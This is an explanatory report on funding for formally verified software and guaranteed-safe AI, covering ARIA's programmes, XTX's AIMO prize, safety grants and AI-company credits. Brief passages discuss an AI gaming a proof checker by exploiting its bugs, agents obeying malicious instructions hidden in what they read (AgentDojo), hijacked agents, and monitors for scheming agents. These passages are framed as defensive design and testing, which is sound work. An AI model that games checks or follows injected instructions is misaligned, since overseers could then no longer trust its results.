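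Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. The deadline for bids, 1 October 2025, was already close. ARIA had paid the first-phase teams for their time, but teams without first-phase money could also bid, and they would have done so at their own expense. Withdrawing a prize at a similar point would do more harm, because every entrant would have worked at its own expense.

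The £18 million was a commitment that never became an award, as those terms were used for the invented grid challenge. ARIA redirected its effort to the tools, which it now wanted to cover software and hardware verification and multi-agent AI systems as well as physical machinery. Its announcement included no figure for this change. The programme's headline figure was still £59 million when the £20 million cybersecurity call opened, so the money for the call presumably came from funds ARIA had meant for machine learning, applications or both.

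In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second applications phase, which undercut the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper protects the public from a dangerous AI model only while people cannot reach such a model another way. A single open release would defeat the arrangement, so every leading developer would have to hold back its strongest models, which in practice would probably require an agreement between governments. ARIA had worked on the hypothesis that high-risk models might stay out of open circulation, but concluded that the pace of progress had proved it false.

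This is a good reason to stop relying on gatekeepers against misuse, but a weaker one to stop building verified controllers, since a grid operator needs a bound on blackouts whatever models strangers can download. Dalrymple's argument from urgency supports the decision better. He now expects AI to change society sooner than he once thought, and he points out that feedback comes much faster in information technology than in other fields. A team can attack a verified firewall the week it is finished, while a grid operator might take years to trust a new controller.

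Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, and a formally verified firewall could protect them. ARIA had a precedent for this kind of work in DARPA's HACMS programme, which its incoming chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led. Dalrymple then became technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the ARIA programme since before it began, took over as director.

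### What the £20 million buys

ARIA opened the cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. It asked blue teams to build production-quality, security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties, and to make AI central to the work. Blue-team proposals of up to five pages were due on 1 July. The first projects were to start on 1 September, 15 weeks after the call opened, and all were to finish by the end of November 2027.

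ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one red team at £2 million to £3 million. £20 million would not cover the top of every range, which comes to about £24 million.

| Blue teams | Each receives | Red team receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £2.5 million | £2 million | £9.5 million |
| 6 | £2.5 million | £2 million | £17 million |
| 5 | £3.5 million | £3 million | £20.5 million |
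| 6 | £3.5 million | £3 million | £24 million |

Six blue teams at the top rate would cost £21 million, excluding the red team. With a red team at £2 million, six blue teams could receive an average of at most £3 million each. ARIA also said it might give extra money to a team whose work was ready for wider use, but the table includes no money for that.

The projects run in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a declared specification under a stated threat model, a description of what an attacker can do. Meanwhile, the red team watches this work with full viewing access and prepares its attacks. In the seventh week, the red team tries to break each system and writes a reproducible report. In the eighth, the blue teams study the reports and agree on a new target with ARIA.

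The first projects start about 65 weeks before the programme ends. ARIA has also scheduled a workshop after the third cycle and a closing showcase, so seven cycles is a reasonable estimate.

ARIA expects most of each award to go on a team of two to four people and on computing, for which it suggests an average of up to £200,000 per cycle. Over seven cycles that comes to up to £1.4 million, or between 40 and 56 per cent of a blue team's award. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, computing for the scored round cost about 1.2 per cent of the prize money. The figures aren't directly comparable, because DARPA paid to run finished programs for a single round, while ARIA pays for months of AI-driven design and proof search. But a sponsor who wants AI to find the proofs should expect computing to cost about as much as people.

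ARIA gives the blue teams, which build the systems, research funding that covers all their costs. It hires the red team under a service contract that pays it for delivering its reports in each cycle. No organisation may serve on both sides. Since the red team's pay does not depend on how many systems it breaks, it has no financial reason to exaggerate a minor fault or to keep looking for faults after it has written its report. A bounty for each successful attack would give it a financial reason to keep looking.

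If the red team attacks five systems in each of seven cycles, its fee is roughly £57,000 to £86,000 per attack, including the six weeks of preparation. One week of attack would be weak evidence that an ordinary product was secure, because an attacker might find a flaw on the eighth or ninth day. Here the proof already rules out whole classes of flaw, so the red team can concentrate on what the proof leaves out, such as a missing line in the specification or an assumption about the operating system.

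Blue teams keep ownership of their software but must publish every specification and proof so that outsiders can check their claims. If a team has done nothing to bring its system into use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require an open licence. DARPA made its finalists release their whole systems, which is harder on companies that hope to sell the product.

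### Eight projects and a call that stayed open

By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than the six blue teams it had planned. According to its programme page, the subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, but the page omits names and individual sums. It is unclear whether the eight include the red team, which matters for the budget. At the advertised rates, seven blue teams and a red team would cost at least £19.5 million, and eight blue teams and a separate red team at least £22 million. Either the red team is among the eight and nearly every team is receiving the lowest rate, or some awards are below the advertised range, or ARIA has added money.

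Having seven blue teams also strains the red team. ARIA told red-team applicants to expect three to five blue teams at once. With seven, the estimated fee per attack falls to between £41,000 and £61,000, and the same people must understand seven unrelated systems in six weeks.

ARIA is still accepting applications for blue teams but no longer for a red team, which suggests that it has chosen one. It said from the outset that it would take late applications into early 2027 and add new teams to the cycles as they arrived, so the continued search is not evidence that the first round went badly. An open call makes sense because the limits of AI-written proofs shift every few months, and a target that was out of reach in July may be practical by December. It would also let ARIA fill gaps left by its first choices.

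According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the second round opened on 4 September and closed on 31 October, and applicants were due to hear back by 30 November, so the eight projects may include teams from either round. ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects this way and may make no awards in a given round.

Teams chosen in the second round could probably start in January 2027 and complete about five cycles. The advertised award was still £2.5 million to £3.5 million, so unless ARIA negotiates smaller sums, they could receive as much for five cycles as the first teams receive for seven. A prize contest on these terms would face complaints about fairness, but ARIA's teams do not compete for a common reward. Each team has its own target, and ARIA judges the result on the strength of the whole case, including how precise the specification is, how well the system withstood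 attack and whether anyone is likely to use it.

### What the sprints can show

The call tests how fast teams can produce verified software. Engineers have produced it for many years, but at a price few buyers would pay. By ARIA's figures, the proof of seL4, a small operating system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that pace, a blue team of two to four people would verify roughly 80 to 160 lines in a six-week build. To finish a 2,000-line component in that time, the team would have to work about 13 to 25 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the seL4 proof covered everything the code does, and a blue team may prove only selected properties.

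AI has already made some of this practical. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models were given 12,504 specifications and had to write a program and a proof for each. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better. But ARIA's teams must write their own specifications, whereas the benchmark supplied them.

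In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann gives a more realistic example. The organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Compression has an unusually clean specification that fits in one sentence. Ammann concedes that getting the specification right for a real system, and doing it at scale, remains hard.

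One of ARIA's suggested targets shows how much more there is to state. SSH is the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers from a distance, and a flaw in an SSH server can hand an attacker control of the machine. The threat model is a stranger who sends arbitrary bytes to the server. The team would have to prove that:

- no input can corrupt the server's memory
- the login procedure moves only through the steps that the published standard allows
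- a session opens only after an authorised user has completed the login
- all of this still holds when several events happen at once

The proof would assume that the cryptographic routines and the operating system work correctly. ARIA also excludes several common forms of attack from the call's aims, including phishing, misconfigured systems and tampering with suppliers. It estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place.

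ARIA also suggests that a team verify a proof checker. Training an AI system to produce accepted proofs rewards it for finding a bug that makes the checker accept a false one, and a $10 million prize would give human entrants the same incentive. The organisers of a guaranteed-safe AI contest should therefore choose a well-tested checker, or preferably two independent ones, before they publish the rules.

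Two of the targets concern AI systems themselves. For the first, a team would build an output path that puts every message, tool request or command from an AI model through a fixed series of checks, and would prove that nothing can bypass them. The proof would not cover whether the checks are effective. For the second, each AI agent would run in its own compartment and hold unforgeable digital permits for the files, tools and networks it may use. ARIA assumes that an attacker can take over the agent, and asks for a proof that the agent still cannot exceed its permits.

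Applied to the grid, such a system could guarantee that the controller sends commands only to the batteries and power stations assigned to it. A hijacked or mistaken controller could still cause a blackout while staying within its permits.

That difference shows what ARIA gave up when it turned to cybersecurity. The software's own code and a description of the hardware and network around it largely serve as the world model, and engineers can specify much of that exactly. They do not have to model weather, demand or human behaviour. The properties are also mostly absolute. An intruder either can or cannot open a session without logging in, so the teams do not need to bound a probability such as one in ten thousand. None of the suggested targets requires a proof about what a trained neural network will decide.

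In its revised thesis, ARIA still expects its tools to support AI control in fields such as energy grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials, and puts the possible benefits at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A few of the nine applications teams may receive extensions. But the planned second phase was meant to take the programme from early studies to working demonstrations in those fields, and ARIA has not announced a replacement. A sponsor funding the grid challenge could build on ARIA's languages, tools and early models, but would have to pay for the remaining work.

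### Scaling Trust and its Arena

ARIA is also preparing an open competition under a separate programme called Scaling Trust. ARIA has committed nearly £50 million to the programme, which aims to let AI agents acting for different people deal with one another securely. For instance, an agent that buys parts from another company's agent needs a way to confirm who it is dealing with and what was agreed, even when the other side may be trying to cheat.

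ARIA's *Funded projects* for Scaling Trust lists seven teams that are building tools. Martin Kleppmann at the University of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry at the SINE Foundation lead one on cryptographic infrastructure. Amanda Prorok, also at Cambridge, is working on watermarks hidden in robots' movements, which would help others confirm what is controlling a machine. Two more teams work on theory. Part of their research, on "self-proving" models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer, comes close to guaranteed-safe AI. ARIA awards further grants every quarter, and all the work is open source by default.

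The tools and the agents built from them will compete in the Arena, where they will face open-ended tasks while opponents try to disrupt them. ARIA gives no prize sum in its account of the funded projects, so the nearly £50 million should not be counted as prize money. It also should not be added to the £59 million as funding for guaranteed-safe AI, because most of the funded teams work on how agents can deal with each other securely, not on proving how an agent will behave.

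Unlike the blue-team cycles, the Arena could rank entries against one another. Rankings suit a field in which nobody can yet write down what a good system must do. They would be a poor way to choose the winning grid controller, since a controller could outperform every rival and still miss the one in ten thousand bound. An arena would be more useful before the contest, when hostile players could look for situations that the world model leaves out and the organisers could still correct the model.

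## Philanthropy: prizes and grants for formal reasoning and AI safety

XTX Markets, a London trading firm, and its founder Alex Gerko have committed $51.5 million to AI for mathematics since late 2023. A prize for AI models that solve olympiad problems accounts for $10 million. The other $41.5 million is for grants and donations, some of which fund work on proof tools that a team building guaranteed-safe AI would need. Philanthropists concerned with AI safety have committed tens of millions of dollars more, mostly to tests and experiments, and little of that money appears to have gone to proofs.

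### A prize that holds most of its money back

XTX launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) in November 2023. It consists of a $5 million grand prize and up to $5 million in progress prizes, according to *$10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launched* (2023), a notice from ICMS, a British mathematics centre. The grand prize is for an AI model that reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days.

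AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* sets three conditions. The model must read the problems in the form given to human contestants and write solutions that an expert panel can grade. It must reach gold standard in an AIMO-approved competition. Its makers must have followed the prize's public-sharing rules by the time they receive the money.

The first three progress rounds used a simpler test. Teams submitted programs through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and each program tackled 50 problems with whole-number answers, which a computer can mark. The first round used problems well below IMO difficulty. Its purse was $1.048 million, but under the AIMO Prize rules the top five teams could share only $253,952. The organisers reserved the rest, about 76 per cent, for the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both the public problem set and the private one that decided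 the ranking. If no team did, the money would roll over to the next year's purse. Winners had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

Team Numina won that round and received $131,072, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). The contest had 1,161 teams. First place in the second round was worth twice as much, and a team from the chip company NVIDIA won it, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a thread on a forum for users of the proof language Lean, gives the sums for the third round. First place would pay about $270,000, and a score of 47 would pay $1,589,248.

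| Round | Advertised purse | Winning score | First prize | Held back for 47/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | $1.048 million | 29/50 | $131,072 | $794,624, unclaimed |
| Second, 2025 | $2.097 million | 34/50 | $262,144 | $1,589,248, unclaimed |
| Third, 2026 | About $2.1 million | Below 47/50 | About $270,000 offered | $1,589,248, unclaimed |

The withheld amount for the second round and the total prize money for the third are estimates. They assume that each of the five prizes was half the one above it, a pattern that fits the first round's total exactly.

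Nakago (2026), one of the competitors, says in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that nobody reached 47 in the third round. The top leaderboard score in April 2026 was 46, but Nakago describes a big reshuffle in the final results, so 46 may not have been the winning score.

The three purses add up to $5.24 million, which is more than XTX set aside for all the progress prizes, but this total counts the rolled-over money two or three times. The second round's reserve is exactly double the first round's, which would happen if XTX carried forward the unclaimed $794,624 and added the same amount again. The third round's reserve did not grow. If the money rolled over this way, the three rounds involved about $2.86 million of separate money, of which $1.59 million remained unclaimed at the end.

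The two confirmed first prizes total $393,216, or 3.9 per cent of the $10 million. If XTX paid all five places in all three rounds on the halving scale, it paid out about $1.27 million, or 12.7 per cent. This is an upper estimate for ranked places, because the first round's rules also required a minimum performance. It excludes any side prizes and a fourth contest that began in June 2026.

XTX kept about three-quarters of the prize money in each contest for a score that nobody reached, so it ran three large public contests for little more than a million dollars in ranked prizes. That figure excludes the organisers' costs. The third round alone needed 110 original problems, because a model might already have seen published ones during training. DARPA did nearly the opposite in its AI Cyber Challenge, where only 29 per cent of the prize money depended on the final.

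### A right answer that nobody could pick out

The unclaimed money is weak evidence about the limits of AI in general, because the rules restricted both the models and the hardware. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a competitor's analysis of the third round, notes that commercial models with enough computing power had solved all 50 of the second round's problems. The best contest entry solved 34. In the third round, each program could use one H100, a high-end AI chip, for at most five hours. After start-up and a safety margin, Nitarach's program had less than six minutes for each problem.

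That limit kept the cost of judging low. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, a five-hour run costs about $15, so running a thousand entries twice would cost about $30,000. By comparison, DARPA spent $359,000 on the scored round for seven finalists.

It also left teams with a difficulty that bears directly on guaranteed-safe AI. Most of them had a model attempt each problem several times and then submitted the most common answer. This works when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. But if it gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30 per cent of the time, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be submitted.

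Nitarach's best run scored 42. The organisers' tests suggested that the same model, given 20 attempts at each problem, would produce at least one right answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, with a margin of error from 43 to 48. With 100 attempts, it would do so on about 49. The model could therefore produce enough right answers to win the $1.59 million, although the five-hour limit left no room for 100 attempts. Nakago attributes the gap to the programs' inability to identify which of their answers were right.

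A proof checker, which the AIMO contest did not provide, would remove that difficulty because a team could test a hundred candidate certificates for the grid controller and keep any that passed. But writing a machine-checked proof is usually harder than guessing a whole number, so fewer of each hundred candidates would probably be correct.

Luck also had a large effect on the ranking. Nitarach ran one unchanged program 21 times and got scores from 34 to 42, with an average of 39.3. None of the 23 or so changes he tested reliably improved on it. He estimates that each run had about a 5.6 per cent chance of reaching 42, so a team with 42 attempts would have about a 91 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. The organisers ran each final entry twice and averaged the scores, which reduced the effect of luck but did not remove it.

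Nakago argues that the contest rewarded erratic programs. He calculates that if 200 teams submit a program whose scores vary widely, about four will reach 45 by chance. A steadier program with a higher average will almost never beat all four. He traces much of the variation to a rule that made programs solve the problems one at a time in random order, so they had to save time for later problems without seeing them. He suggests showing all the problems at the start.

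A ranking that rewards luck would be a serious fault in a safety contest, since a grid operator wants a controller that performs steadily. If a guaranteed-safe AI challenge used simulated trials to award progress prizes, the organisers would need to run each entry many times and rank it by its poor results as well as its average. A valid proof avoids this problem because it remains valid even if it was found by luck.

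### Whether anyone has won the $5 million

XTX does not appear to have announced a grand prize winner by early December 2026, although an openly released model has now reached the required standard. NVIDIA's Nemotron system officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point more than a gold medal required. NVIDIA released the specially trained models, their training data, the code and the submitted solutions, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes.

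Whether that should win the prize depends on which version of the terms applies. The launch notice offered the money to the first publicly shared model "capable of achieving" gold, and Nemotron seems to meet that condition. The later terms require the model to enter a competition approved by the AIMO Prize, which runs independently of the IMO. If the committee never approved the IMO itself, a gold-standard score there would not win the prize.

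XTX has most likely committed the $5 million but not yet paid it. If it has paid without a prominent announcement, the estimated payout would rise from 12.7 to about 63 per cent of the $10 million.

In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) opened another contest, with six IMO-style problems and expert grading of proofs. Its terms are much closer to the grand prize's than those of the earlier rounds, in which answers were whole numbers. Entrants may build only on OLMo, SmolLM or Apertus, three model families whose developers publish their training data as well as the models. Nemotron is not among them, so NVIDIA could not enter its IMO system.

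The restriction applies to the base model, and teams can still train it further. *FM Pochi 32B*, for example, is a proof-writing model based on OLMo. Its developers converted OLMo to the vocabulary used by the Chinese company DeepSeek and then trained it to match a teacher model's predictions word by word. If the contest accepts models made this way, an entry could have a fully open base but get much of its skill from a less open model.

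A sponsor of a guaranteed-safe AI challenge could face the same dispute over eligibility. If an AI company published a verified grid controller before the contest's final, the sponsor would have to choose between paying a company that never entered and continuing to offer money for something that already exists. This would be easier to settle in the rules, before any entrant has a stake in the answer. The risk is substantial because AI advances faster than prize contests do. XTX set its goal in November 2023, and company models reached it in July 2025. ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award for a similar reason.

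Even if the AIMO grand prize had been awarded, it would not have produced a machine-checked proof, because entrants write their solutions for human readers. When someone raised the third round on the Lean forum, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who advises the AIMO Prize, replied that it had "nothing to do with Lean". Expert graders are still worth paying for. Moshkov and colleagues found that their system's own verifier and a separate panel of AI judges both gave the IMO entry about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The entire difference came from two problems where the AI judges had credited flawed proofs. A blackout certificate accepted by AI judges alone could contain the same kind of error.

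### Grants for mathematics and for Lean

XTX has put more money into grants than into its prize. In December 2024 it launched the AI for Math Fund, which the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy runs, with $9.2 million. By the time the first winners were announced in 2025, the fund had grown to $18 million for 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each if the grants used all of it.

XTX then added $13.5 million, which brought the total to $31.5 million (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2025). The announcement is dated 5 March 2025, but the year must be a mistake for 2026, because the text describes the 2025 winners and invites applications until 30 March 2026. It calls the $18 million the "initial" commitment, so that figure already includes the $9.2 million. Adding all three announcements together would give $40.7 million and overstate the fund by nearly a third.

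The headline total grew in 2026, but the new round of grants has $10.5 million, about 42 per cent less than the 2025 round. The other $3 million is for micro-grants and similar support. At the first round's average grant size, $10.5 million would pay for about 17 projects. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* offers grants of $100,000 to $1 million for 12 to 24 months of work, with decisions scheduled for August 2026. It also offers seed grants of up to $100,000 and ten-week student fellowships worth $20,000 to $30,000. Recipients must make their code, datasets and research open to everyone.

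Some of the 2025 projects translate research papers into a form that a computer can check. Others connect Lean to existing mathematical software, such as the algebra program Macaulay2, or study what makes some proofs harder than others. Renaissance Philanthropy wants projects that no single university or company laboratory is likely to take on. Much of what a guaranteed-safe AI challenge would need before it opened is work of this kind, such as shared libraries and translators between tools, which teams have little reason to build for their rivals.

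Gerko's own gift supports formal proof more directly. In 2025 he donated $10 million to the Mathlib Initiative and to a new interface from the nonprofit that develops Lean. Mathlib is the world's largest library of computer-verified mathematics. Volunteers have written and reviewed most of it, and a shortage of reviewers slows its growth. The initiative hires professional reviewers and builds software to speed up their work. The interface will combine Lean code with ordinary language, so mathematicians can use it with less training.

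Mathlib already contains much of the theory behind the risk score B in the grid example, so a safety team working in Lean could cite those results instead of proving them again. The team would still have to describe the generators, the weather and the neural network in Lean. The AI for Math Fund is unlikely to pay for that work, because its purpose is to advance mathematics.

A fair estimate of the support for formal proof is between $10 million and the full $41.5 million. Gerko's $10 million clearly supports it, but the fund does not divide its $31.5 million between formal and informal methods, and some of its grants will go to AI that reasons in ordinary language. The fund's first $18 million has gone to named projects, while most of the olympiad prize has no recipient.

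### Safety money mostly buys tests and experiments

Philanthropists have also funded AI safety directly, through prizes and grants. The table lists the main examples and the amounts committed. It includes two of the prizes described with the earlier proposals.

| Source of money | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 in prizes | Benchmarks that measure risks from AI |
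| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million in grants | 27 projects on the science of AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | About $40 million in planned grants | Technical research in 21 areas |
| SFC, 2026 | $5 million to $20 million prize | Inspections of AI companies by their rivals |
| ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 | At least $100,000 in prizes | Algorithms that estimate a neural network's average output |

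The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran the SafeBench competition with money from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. It awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. One of the $50,000 prizes went to AgentDojo, which tests whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

A benchmark like that would be a useful early filter for the grid challenge. If it showed that a controller follows a forged message that appears to come from a power station, the organisers could reject the entry before paying anyone to examine its proof. A good score would still not prove that the controller meets the blackout bound.

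SafeBench also shows that a small safety prize can be effective when researchers would do much of the work anyway. Academic teams already write benchmarks to publish them, and a $20,000 prize rewards them for choosing a safety topic and finishing the benchmark. Few teams have a similar reason to build a world model of an electricity grid, so prizes of this size would probably attract little work on one.

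Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Most of the 21 research areas it listed involved experiments on language models, such as attempts to make them misbehave or studies of what happens inside them.

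The area closest to a formal guarantee was "white-box estimation of rare misbehavior", in which researchers would use a model's internal workings to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to show up in testing. The result would resemble the grid's one in ten thousand bound, but it would be an estimate, not a proof. The ARC challenge covers a simpler version of this problem.

An even split of the $40 million would have given this area about $1.9 million. That is a rough estimate, since Coefficient Giving planned no such split and could move money towards the best proposals. Neither it nor Schmidt Sciences appears to have published a total for formal guarantees, so nobody can calculate the actual share from their headline figures.

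SafeBench, SFC and the ARC challenge together offer between $5.35 million and $20.35 million in prizes, none of which requires a proof that an AI system is safe. The ARC challenge is the closest in subject to provable AI safety, but its guaranteed minimum of $100,000 is less than Team Numina won for answering 29 school-level mathematics problems.

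## AI companies: credits, donations and their own research

AI companies support outside security and mathematics work mostly with credits for their own models rather than cash. Since April 2026, Anthropic has promised up to $135 million in credits for defensive security, compared with $4 million in donations. The companies also do their own research, and investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into start-ups that produce machine-checked proofs. Almost none of this money is tied to a public contest.

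### Credits for the AI Cyber Challenge

According to DARPA, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. Each of the seven finalists received $50,000 from each company, or $150,000 in total, to use while developing its system. The three companies had also given each team $5,000 in credits for the semifinal. Microsoft gave semifinal teams credits for Azure, its cloud service, but DARPA did not put a value on them.

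*New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security* (Sabin, 2025), a newsletter from the news site Axios, gives a much higher figure of more than $1 million each from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. That would total over $4 million, whereas DARPA's figures for the final add up to $1.05 million. The semifinal credits are too small to explain the difference, because even if each company gave $5,000 to each of about 40 teams, its total for both rounds would be only about $550,000.

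Axios may have reported the three companies' joint total of $1.05 million as the amount each one gave, but this is a guess and does not explain Microsoft's share. DARPA's figure is safer to use because it comes from the organiser and includes the amount per team.

Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, published what every finalist spent in the scored round.

| Finalist | Models | Other computing | Total cost per point scored |
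|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | $73,900 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | $18,500 | $181 |
| Theori | $11,500 | $20,300 | $151 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | $12,200 | $63,200 | $490 |
| Shellphish | $2,900 | $54,900 | $425 |
| 42-beyond-bug | $1,100 | $38,700 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | $631 | $7,100 | $751 |

The spending on models adds up to about $78,800, close to the $82,000 on Carney's slides. The donated credits were worth about 13 times as much. The companies gave the credits for developing the systems, while the spending on models came from a set budget that each team had for the scored final. If the teams used most of their credits, they used far more model time preparing for the final than competing in it.

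A contest in guaranteed-safe AI would need larger donations, because $150,000 in credits would not cover one cycle of computing at the top of the range ARIA suggests for its blue teams.

### Project Glasswing and other security money

Anthropic's largest pledge of credits is for finding software flaws. It committed up to $100 million in credits to *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept this model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting such flaws. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also received access.

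Partners receiving the credits were to use the model for defensive security and, as far as they could, share what they learned. Once the research preview ended, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens. The $100 million is a ceiling, and Anthropic does not appear to have published how much of it the partners used.

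The cash donations totaled $4 million, or 4% of that ceiling. Anthropic gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

The cash mattered because people had to fix the flaws the project found. After about a month, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been patched. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. A guaranteed-safe AI challenge would have a similar imbalance. Credits could pay for the search for the grid certificate, but the power engineers would have to be paid in cash.

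In August Anthropic announced a second pledge, the Defender Advantage Fund, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund provides $35 million in credits for open-source security. One of its three grant areas is work that makes software resistant to whole classes of attack, which is the benefit ARIA expects from formal verification. Anthropic does not mention proofs, but a team proving properties of a widely used library could plausibly apply. The fund is starting with a few large pilot grants.

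ARIA suggests a maximum of £1.4 million per team for computing. Credits worth $35 million would cover this for well over a dozen teams, if the teams spent their whole computing budget on Anthropic's models.

Credits may be of little use to a red team that isn't allowed to use the models for attacks. Anthropic blocks some security work on its models by default and relaxes the blocks for users it has vetted. In October it divided this vetting programme into three tiers and said that Glasswing members would move into one of them. The organisers of a challenge would need to arrange both credits and vetted access for their red team before the first attack.

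The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security a few weeks before Glasswing. Almeida (2026) lists the backers as Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub, and DeepMind is part of Google, so the money came from five corporate groups. If each group gave the same amount, it gave $2.5 million, which is also what Anthropic donated to the same two bodies under Glasswing. The two announcements may therefore include the same $2.5 million. If so, the companies' cash for open-source security totals $14 million rather than $16.5 million.

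### Donations to AI safety and mathematics

Companies have made smaller commitments in the two fields closest to guaranteed-safe AI.

| Recipient | Company money | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, from 2023 | Part of a fund of more than $10 million | Research grants |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | £5.6 million from OpenAI, out of £27 million | Research funding |
| Simons Foundation effort, October 2026 | $5 million from OpenAI and an unstated sum from Anthropic, out of $15 million | "Funding and resources" |
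| Google's AI for Math Initiative, October 2025 | Not published | Funding and access to tools |
| Lean's nonprofit developer | $300,000 from Harmonic | Donation |

The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The four companies fund it jointly with philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, but the forum does not say how much each side gave. In December 2025 the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, to share more than $5 million. Their projects include monitors for scheming AI agents and tests of biological risk. None of the project titles mentions proofs or formal verification.

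The fund's first-round rules would have excluded most such work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, only projects that studied deployed versions of general-purpose models were eligible. A grid controller built for a contest would have been neither deployed nor general-purpose. The forum now plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

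The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total in the government announcement that Granted AI reproduces. Microsoft and others also support the fund.

The largest commitment in mathematics is a $15 million effort that the Simons Foundation (2026), a New York research charity, launched with OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the money will support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. OpenAI's online collection alone listed 719 mathematical manuscripts in mid-October, and human review on that scale is expensive. Machine-checked proofs would remove much of the cost, because reviewers would have to check only the formal statements.

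*Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative* (Kohli and Rives, 2025) names five institutions that Google supports, including Imperial College London and the Institute for Advanced Study. They receive money from Google.org, the company's charitable arm, and access to tools such as AlphaProof, which completes formal proofs. The announcement doesn't say how much the support is worth, so an estimate can't include a figure for it.

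Harmonic, a start-up whose model Aristotle uses the Lean language to check its answers, donated $300,000 to Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. In *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, Harmonic describes Lean's verification system as the backbone of its mission. The donation is 3 per cent of the $10 million that Alex Gerko gave to Lean-related work.

### Investment in proof start-ups

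Harmonic has raised much more from investors than it has given to Lean. According to press reports, it had raised about $295 million by November 2025, and its rival Axiom had raised $64 million in its first round that autumn. Both totals are a year old and may now be too low.

Newer companies work directly on verifying software. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that &Truth, founded early in 2026, plans to check code in many programming languages and generate proofs that outsiders can inspect. Its $70 million first round is close to the value of ARIA's £59 million programme. The London start-up Sequent raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*.

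These sums are investments in businesses and should not count as support for a challenge, but they may lower its cost. &Truth plans to make its basic libraries open source, and contest teams could buy or license the start-ups' tools.

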